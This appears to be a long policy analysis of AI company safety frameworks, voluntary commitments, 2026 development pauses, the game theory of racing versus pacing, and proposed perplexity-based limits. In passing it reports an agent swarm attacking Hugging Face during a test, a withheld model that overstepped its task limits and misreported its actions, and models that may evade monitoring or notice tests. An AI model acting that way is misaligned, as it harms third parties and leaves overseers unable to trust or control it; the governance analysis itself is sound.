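This threshold worked well. Anthropic spent a significant amount of money on safeguards it could have argued it didn't need, and says it would have developed them more slowly without the policy. It also says the cost was reasonable, so the episode shows only that the company will follow its own rule when it can afford to.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have the same basic parts. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set two levels for each type of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open up entirely new routes, and needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical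 capability levels and tests for early signs that a model is approaching one. Both companies make the final decision themselves.

They had also all left themselves room to do less if rivals did less. In February 2025 Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry. In April OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

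### Who can change the rule

The main weakness of any such framework is that the company that wrote it can change it. In 1976 a biologist who found the NIH guidelines inconvenient had to persuade the NIH to change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the company's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

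Most of the changes have defensible reasons. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because they went out of date, and instead asked its staff to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. It also began requiring full assessments every six months rather than every three, because the shorter interval left no time to improve the tests. Both changes seem sensible, but they also gave the company more freedom to judge its own performance.

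A change Anthropic made on 14 May 2025, shortly before it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, is harder to assess. Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders or from any employee working under pressure from a foreign state. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than from theft, and that few employees were capable of theft anyway.

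That is a decent argument, and Anthropic published it. But the company loosened the rule just as it was about to apply, and nobody outside can tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change. It would help to know whether Anthropic would have made the same change if it had already met the stricter standard.

In its biggest revision, on 24 February 2026, Anthropic split its policy into two columns, one for what it will do regardless of its rivals and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved many of the most demanding safeguards from its own commitments to its recommendations.

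| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals |
| Keeping states from stealing model weights | Anthropic's own commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic had to make a safety case once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | One much higher threshold, with a safety case only recommended |
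| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, plus a public list of safety goals |

The critics' best evidence that this was a retreat is that the default changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals lacked them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Companies often can't tell what their rivals are doing, and in that case the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards, while the new one leaves the weaker ones in place.

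The promise to stop also gave Anthropic a stronger reason not to go ahead with a dangerous launch. Williams and Freund argue that breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas few people will react to a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies the launch. They also feared that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy would now weaken their own without adopting the new reports.

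Anthropic's defenders reply that the old promise was never as strong as people thought. A footnote in the 2023 policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened this exception to cover any rival about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Some of the higher safeguards may also have been impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic pointed out that RAND, the research organisation that defines the security levels AI companies use, considers the highest of them currently out of reach.

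Williams and Freund were rather negative about the revision at first but came around to it. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and stop, which would mean losing its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to play down how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they thought was best.

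Another argument for the change is that the old thresholds gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one, because the consequences would have been so serious. Any rule with consequences creates this incentive, and the usual remedy is to have someone else check compliance. Anthropic does this only to a limited extent. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report only when a model is close to automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review in other cases.

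Anthropic was honest that its revision promised less than before. But it was less honest in the years leading up to the revision, when, as Williams and Freund point out, it gave people the impression that the promise to stop was binding and didn't correct them.

Anthropic could also have offered more in exchange. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of safety staffing, or board approval before the launch of any model above a certain capability, neither of which depends on what rivals do. They add that a company that blames competition for its retreat should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since done so, proposing a law in November 2026 that would include mandatory testing. He wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." The blogger thezvi considered this remark conclusive in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

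The revision also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with a passage on cyberattack capabilities, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. Anthropic gave no reason, though Williams and Freund guess that it no longer expected these risks to lead to catastrophe. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed five months later were far from catastrophic, so the old policy would probably not have prevented them either. Frameworks of this kind cover the worst outcomes, and most of what went wrong in 2026 was much less severe.

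The threshold for automated AI research may be the next to cause trouble. Anthropic considers it crossed if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 the company clarified that the second condition would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because other sources of progress were slowing down.

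In November, METR researchers who had studied Anthropic's internal data estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. This is similar to the threshold in Anthropic's definition, but METR looked at one kind of task and compared progress with the previous year. The definition covers capabilities in general and compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

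People can therefore disagree in good faith about whether Anthropic has crossed its line. If it has, and it also has a clear lead over its rivals, its policy requires it to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgement.

### The promises to the White House

Frameworks are too varied and too recent for anyone to have a good count of how often companies follow them. There is better evidence about a simpler set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers testing models internally and externally, sharing information about risks, securing model weights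 and rewarding people who report flaws. The companies also promised to label AI-made audio and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended the promises to last until laws covered the same issues.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and gave each company a one or a zero on each. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect employees who might steal model weights. Two researchers scored all 480 company-indicator pairs separately, with a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the full team settled the rest. The team used only what the companies had published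 by the end of 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The researchers suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what they promised, so the promises may not have changed much.

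The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because no company met more than two of the three indicators. Even if the other five companies had all met two, the average would have been below 21%.

Labelling of AI-made content had the highest average, at 92%, but companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. On the individual indicators, every company had published its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them, but only Google and Inflection had shown that their trust and safety teams had real power. No company scored on the promise to help citizens understand the nature, limits and impact of the technology, which was the commitment closest to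 public discussion.

These scores are seriously limited because they measure what companies say about themselves. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without saying so and score badly. Some of this silence is justified, since a detailed description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step, even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse.

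The scoring also can't measure how well a company does what it promised. The first commitment is to test models for dangers such as hacking ability, and OpenAI got full marks for the range of risks it tested. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of that kind, so OpenAI was keeping its promise but doing it badly enough to harm another company.

Companies have done no better on newer scorecards. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade AI companies on safety, using public information and a questionnaire. No company got an overall grade above C+ in either of the 2025 editions.

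Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's business, and require companies to report on their progress. A report after six months would have taken the companies little effort, but the White House never asked for one.

### Holding back alone in 2026

A company can also hold back when no rule requires it to. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, and the costs and benefits of both decisions are debatable.

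Early in the year, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos, saying that the model was too good at finding hidden flaws in software. It released a version to the public several months later, according to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*. Amodei has since claimed that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting from February to June.

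In late September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that browses the web and uses apps by itself. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short on staying within the limits of its task and on telling users accurately what it had done. Jain also described a trade-off, since a model that keeps strictly within its limits tends to give up when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

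Anthropic had faced almost the same choice with Mythos 5 and had picked the more persistent version, which it later called a mistake. OpenAI had the advantage of knowing what had happened to both companies that summer. It chose caution, but only briefly. Its successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the market by early December.

Withholding a model from customers also does not by itself restrict its use inside the company, and the summer's break-ins all happened during tests. So OpenAI's pause that September in training and testing its most capable models was probably more useful than cancelling the release, though the cancellation got more press coverage.

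Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company first wanted to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and it moved technical staff to that work. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused general release of new frontier models.

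The third measure was a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because Anthropic loses sales and standing when a model is late, but its researchers keep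 finding better methods during the delay, which they can use when they start training the next model.

The 14-day wait does more, if Anthropic keeps it up the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland's group expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These delays are all far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei's earlier essay on pacing described as valuable.

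The forecasts are all medians from one model of a process nobody has yet seen, with wide uncertainty on either side. The forecasters themselves want AI research to stop as soon as possible while governments negotiate, but they gave Anthropic credit where they could and called the waiting period good practice for longer ones.

Amodei says the delay is for better security and alignment, and any such benefits should be weighed against the lost time. If six weeks of extra work made the next model's weights much harder to steal, that could matter more than a few days' shift in a forecast. Lifland's estimate doesn't cover these benefits, and outsiders can't judge them yet.

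Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably bring out a whistleblower. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts.

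The same post contains some of the best evidence that the delay is real. In October, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its sale of shares that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month, and listed this as a business risk. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did delay something. The blogger reads the repetition as marketing, because Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and then, once the shares were trading, presented it as a sign of leadership.

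Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so it is hard to tell from the price whether investors liked the caution or didn't believe that it would cost much. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, had told Daily Sabah in June that both companies' talk of slowing down looked like "pre-IPO marketing". Anthropic had sold its shares by November, which makes that explanation a little less likely, though a listed company still cares about its share price.

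Another LessWrong reader pointed out that the delay was also easier to bear because OpenAI had stopped for safety work that autumn too. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. The same lack of information limits Anthropic's promises to match its rivals' safeguards, because the company can match only the safeguards it can see.

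## Rules competitors set together

A company that slows down without knowing whether its rivals will do the same faces a problem that game theorists have studied for decades. In an invented example, two companies, A and B, must each choose between racing and pacing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of a company's model capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The points in the table stand for everything the companies care about, including money, reputation and not causing a disaster.

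| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B paces, company A gets 3 points for pacing and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets nothing for pacing and 1 for racing. A does a point better by racing either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, though both would have got 3 if they had both paced. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or careless, and both may sincerely say in public that everyone should slow down.

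Suppose there is a chance p that outsiders catch a company that races, and that it then loses F points. On average, racing is worth 4 − pF against a rival that paces and 1 − pF against a rival that races, so pacing is better in both cases if pF is greater than 1. If outsiders catch half of all racers, F has to be more than 2, but if they catch one in ten, it has to be more than 10, which is two and a half times the most a company can gain by racing. Independent inspection raises p, and fines, lost contracts and public disgrace raise F, but raising one makes no difference if the other is zero.

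After Asilomar, biologists who broke the rules on recombinant DNA were likely to be caught because they needed to publish, and they faced a heavy penalty because they depended on NIH grants.

Real companies make this choice many times, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose A and B both pace until one races, after which both race for good. A company that breaks the truce gains 1 point now but loses 2 in every later round, so it ends up worse off on average unless the chance of each further round is below one in three. Companies that expect to compete for years should therefore be able to cooperate without outside penalties, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

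Recursive self-improvement undermines this hope, because a company that expects its lead to become permanent has little to fear from its rivals in the next round.

### Five ways to change the game

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identified five general factors that make AI companies likely to cooperate on safety. These factors correspond to numbers in the game.

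| Factor | What it means | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the other to pace | Raise the chance that B paces |
| Shared upside | Pacing together is worth more | Raise the 3 |
| Low exposure | Pacing alone costs less | Raise the 0 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | Lower the 4 |
| Shared downside | Racing together is worse | Lower the 1 |

In this example, trust alone doesn't make pacing the better choice for A. Even if A is 99% sure that B will pace, racing is still a point better. Trust would matter if customers punished a lone racer so that it got 2 points instead of 4. A should then pace whenever it thought B was more likely than not to pace.

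Fear of disaster helps less than one might expect. Suppose both companies came to believe that if both raced, each would lose 1 point instead of gaining 1. Neither would then want to race if the other was racing. But A would still get 4 points for racing if B held back, so each company would hope that the other backed down first. That may help explain how executives can sincerely warn of catastrophe and keep building.

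Trust is also harder to establish among more than two companies. By June 2026 Anthropic had pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. If it had five rivals, and each was independently 90% likely to go along, the chance of all five doing so would be only 59%. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is a bit harsh, since the company at least tells its rivals that it won't be the one to hold out. But under such a pledge, one unwilling company can keep all the others from slowing down.

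Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be hardest when the leading developers are close together, because a small cut in safety work could then change who is ahead. The leaders are that close in 2026, when Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

They were careful not to assume that being first is worth a lot. In many industries it isn't, because a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also asked why pharmaceutical companies, which gain a great deal from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulators, courts and customers already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

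### Chemicals and nuclear power

Companies in two American industries have tried to write and run rules together. Chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice among them. Askell and colleagues report that researchers generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, and they cite a 2000 study of Responsible Care that highlighted how hard self-regulation is.

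The suggested explanation is that INPO has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. Responsible Care had no such arrangement. INPO's inspections therefore raise p and the regulator's sanctions provide F, both of which are necessary in the game.

Two industries are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. Power companies often serve separate regions, so an operator that neglects safety doesn't take many customers from its neighbour. An accident at one nuclear plant also turns the public against all of them, so each operator has a strong reason to care about safety at the others. AI companies are also hurt by one another's accidents to some extent, as the scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack showed, but they compete for the same customers all over the world. That makes their problem harder than the nuclear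 industry's, so they probably need sanctions at least as much.

### The race to the top

Amodei replies to this pessimism that good behaviour benefits companies because recruits prefer responsible ones, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the game, a reward for pacing has the same effect as a penalty for racing. If pacing earned a company more than 1 extra point in recruits and reputation, it would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

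There is some evidence that AI developers follow one another on safety and openness. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in writing safety frameworks. After Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let in embedded evaluators, OpenAI made a similar promise. In November OpenAI published a closely guarded measure of how well its models learn during pretraining, and less than two weeks later Anthropic published its own.

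These cases don't show that hiring was the cause. The claim about recruits rests on Amodei's own experience, and thezvi worries that people who want a job at Anthropic will praise whatever practice they think the company wants praised, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. OpenAI also had other reasons to be more open in September, when it was under investigation over the Hugging Face attack.

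The practices that spread are also visible to outsiders. Recruits can't reward a company for restraint they don't know about, and customers can't easily judge how safe a model is. Expensive restraint has spread much less. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop at dangerous thresholds, a promise its rivals had never fully matched. So the race to the top adds something to F, mostly for visible and fairly cheap practices, and doesn't raise p.

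Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. thezvi argues that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward. That seems right, and the pretraining data episode supports it, because the example worked no matter who was in the lead. However, a company far behind the frontier would have little to show its rivals about handling the most dangerous models.

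### Amodei's three steps

By September, Amodei no longer thought that example was enough. On the 12th he called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

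He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. Models then could not competently deceive people or act in the world, so he thought researchers would have had little to study. He compared it to trying to learn about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in interesting ways, so extra time is more useful now. His point about alignment research is reasonable, though governments could also have used the extra time in 2023.

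His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

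Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). We would expect this from the game, since companies in a race that none of them likes should welcome a way out. These responses are weak evidence of what the companies would do if the others actually slowed down.

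Governments were less enthusiastic. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw it as an attempt to shut China out of governing AI. Their reaction is not surprising, since Amodei also wants to keep American restrictions on exports to China. The two governments have since made some progress, and in November Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

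The first step raises p only at companies that let evaluators in and show them enough, because people who work inside a company can see a training run that outsiders can't. thezvi writes that Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators full employee-like access but haven't provided it, because they want to protect their intellectual property. The first step doesn't change F. An evaluator can report that a company is racing, but the company faces no consequences unless somebody acts on the report.

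The second step could raise both, depending on how governments help. Amodei would prefer a law. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he says regulation is the most effective way to pace AI development because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. His November essay set out principles for such a law. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Losing a release would be a very large F, but the ban is only a proposal so far.

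The third step has not changed either number. A hotline may help two governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't help either of them find out whether the other's companies are racing.

Its absence may matter less than Trump's remark implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have already proved, and pick up leaked ideas.

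If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would lose some of the help that keeps them close. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from. But that would slow the spread of new capabilities rather than their growth, so it isn't really pacing.

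In the game, American companies as a group may get a payoff above 0 if they pace while China races. But this is little help to any single American company, because a rival a few weeks behind is a greater threat to it than a rival six months behind.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

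Each company promised four layers of controls, according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes much of the text. First, the company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

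The design is sensible because it addresses the kind of failure that kept OpenAI's incident response leaders from learning about the agents' message board. A board committee that could talk directly to the auditors would also have been more likely to hear the two employees' warning.

But the agreement commits the companies to little. They declared that each "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", so their only obligation to one another is to meet regularly and discuss standards. They set no limit on the pace of development. Amodei had asked for such a limit 17 days earlier, and Trump had rejected it.

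The accord also has no deadlines or penalties. Without a deadline, a company that hasn't hired an auditor can always say that it will, so it's hard to tell when anyone has broken the promise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose an auditor and a method that suit it.

The outside audits could raise p a little if the auditors are good and their findings reach anyone beyond the board. They would catch weak safety controls, but not a company that races ahead with good ones. The accord adds nothing to F except some embarrassment, much like the voluntary commitments of 2023, whose low scorers faced no consequences. Unlike INPO's inspectors, the accord's auditors have no regulator behind them.

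The signatories left room for a law, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start". According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as an achievement in itself and credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. If Sacks's view prevails in the White House, the accord might delay a law by making one seem unnecessary.

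### A limit measured by perplexity

Even with good inspectors and heavy penalties, companies would still need to agree on what counts as racing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit capability growth to a certain rate per year, but it didn't say how to measure that rate.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure. The company has tracked it for years, according to its *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To calculate the model's perplexity, researchers give it text it did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

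A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, so lower is better and a perfect score is 0.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, a perplexity of roughly 2.7 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 2.5. When OpenAI reached 0.76, or 2.1, its model began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

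These differences look tiny, but differences this small may matter more as perplexity falls. No model can predict text perfectly, because some of it is arbitrary, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Pachocki expects that near the lower limit, small reductions in perplexity will mean large gains in intelligence.

He proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. He wants this in place soon because he thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and he doubts that progress on monitoring will keep up.

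Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman backed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Pachocki's measure, perplexity, does not fit easily with such limits, because it can show that a new model is better than the last one but not how far either is ahead of a person. A limit on superiority to humans would need a different test, or at least a good estimate of how each perplexity score compares with human ability.

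Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining results, praised OpenAI for sharing its data and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he thought perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main limitation of perplexity is that it measures only pretraining. Much of what a modern model can do comes from later reinforcement learning, which doesn't change the pretraining score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles.

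| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model. The same mismatch appeared on a smaller scale with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost identical losses but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

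The problem affects more than a few models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A company under a strict limit on pretraining could have made the progress of those years without breaking it.

Kaplan also expected companies to game the measure. Under a limit, a company would want its model to score below its true ability, which is probably easier to arrange than scoring above it. It could, for example, leave most computer code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later.

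Kaplan's remaining worry was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, the stage where badly built tasks can teach models to cheat. In his figures for Anthropic's recent models, the larger pretrained models scored better on automated tests of misalignment. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. He warned that the larger models may just be better at noticing tests. If the pattern is real, though, a limit on pretraining could leave the industry with models that are just as capable but less well behaved.

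Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's objections, that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods and then move faster once the limit is lifted. The same objection applies to Anthropic's own six-week delay.

Pachocki had already admitted several of these problems, including that perplexity misses gains outside pretraining and that companies' scores are hard to compare. Companies use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief made the same point about comparison, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki also wrote of "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies are closer than the headlines about Kaplan's reply might suggest. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model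 can evade monitoring, records of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors, and a wait before a company uses its newest model to build the next.

Kaplan's mixture is better for catching danger, but it would be harder to turn into an agreement. A company can argue for weeks about whether a model can evade monitoring, but a single number is either above a threshold or below it. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that companies can't respond to cheating if there is no clear line between cheating and keeping the agreement.

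Perplexity is also a better number to limit than the computing power used in training, because a limit on computing power, unlike one on perplexity, has to keep falling to have the same effect. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes argues that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan's own disclosure supports this. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

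For now the proposal changes neither p nor F, because Pachocki suggested no initial limit or date, and each company still checks its own compliance. It could raise p a good deal if evaluators ran every company's pretrained model on the same hidden texts, because they could then detect a company that exceeded the limit without having to judge its intentions. They would need many kinds of text, so that no company could hide a strong model by neglecting one kind. F would still need a separate source. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity at the standards meetings the companies promised in the White House Accord, but those meetings can't punish anyone either.

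### Whether competitors may agree at all

Competition law is an obstacle to rules that competitors set together, because it exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, as they would in a pacing agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see such a deal as a restriction on output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to companies that do research together, but the firm says that it covers pacing only in part.

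Amodei knew this, and in September he asked the government for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits. On 18 September, six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei's public request for permission is some evidence against this, since he presumably didn't think he had already made an agreement. But several competitors endorsed a slowdown within hours of one another, and courts can infer an agreement from conduct.

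The risk of a lawsuit makes pacing less attractive. Suppose that joining an agreement lowers a company's payoff by half a point on average because of this risk. Pacing together is then worth 2.5 instead of 3, and pF has to be more than 1.5 before pacing becomes the better choice. The loss falls on the companies that cooperate, and an exemption would remove it. An exemption would also let companies agree on inspections and on penalties for breaking their word, which they can't safely do now, though it wouldn't change p or F directly.

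Whether AI companies should be allowed to agree to slow down depends on whom the agreement would help and harm. Askell and colleagues give two examples of competition that hurts all the companies involved. In a price war, customers gain, so the law is right to forbid companies from agreeing to end it. Competition can also push companies to pollute, which harms everyone else, so an agreement to stop would benefit the public. A slowdown in AI would have some of both effects. Customers would wait longer for better models, and possibly for the medical advances Amodei hopes for, but everyone would face less risk from models that nobody can yet control.

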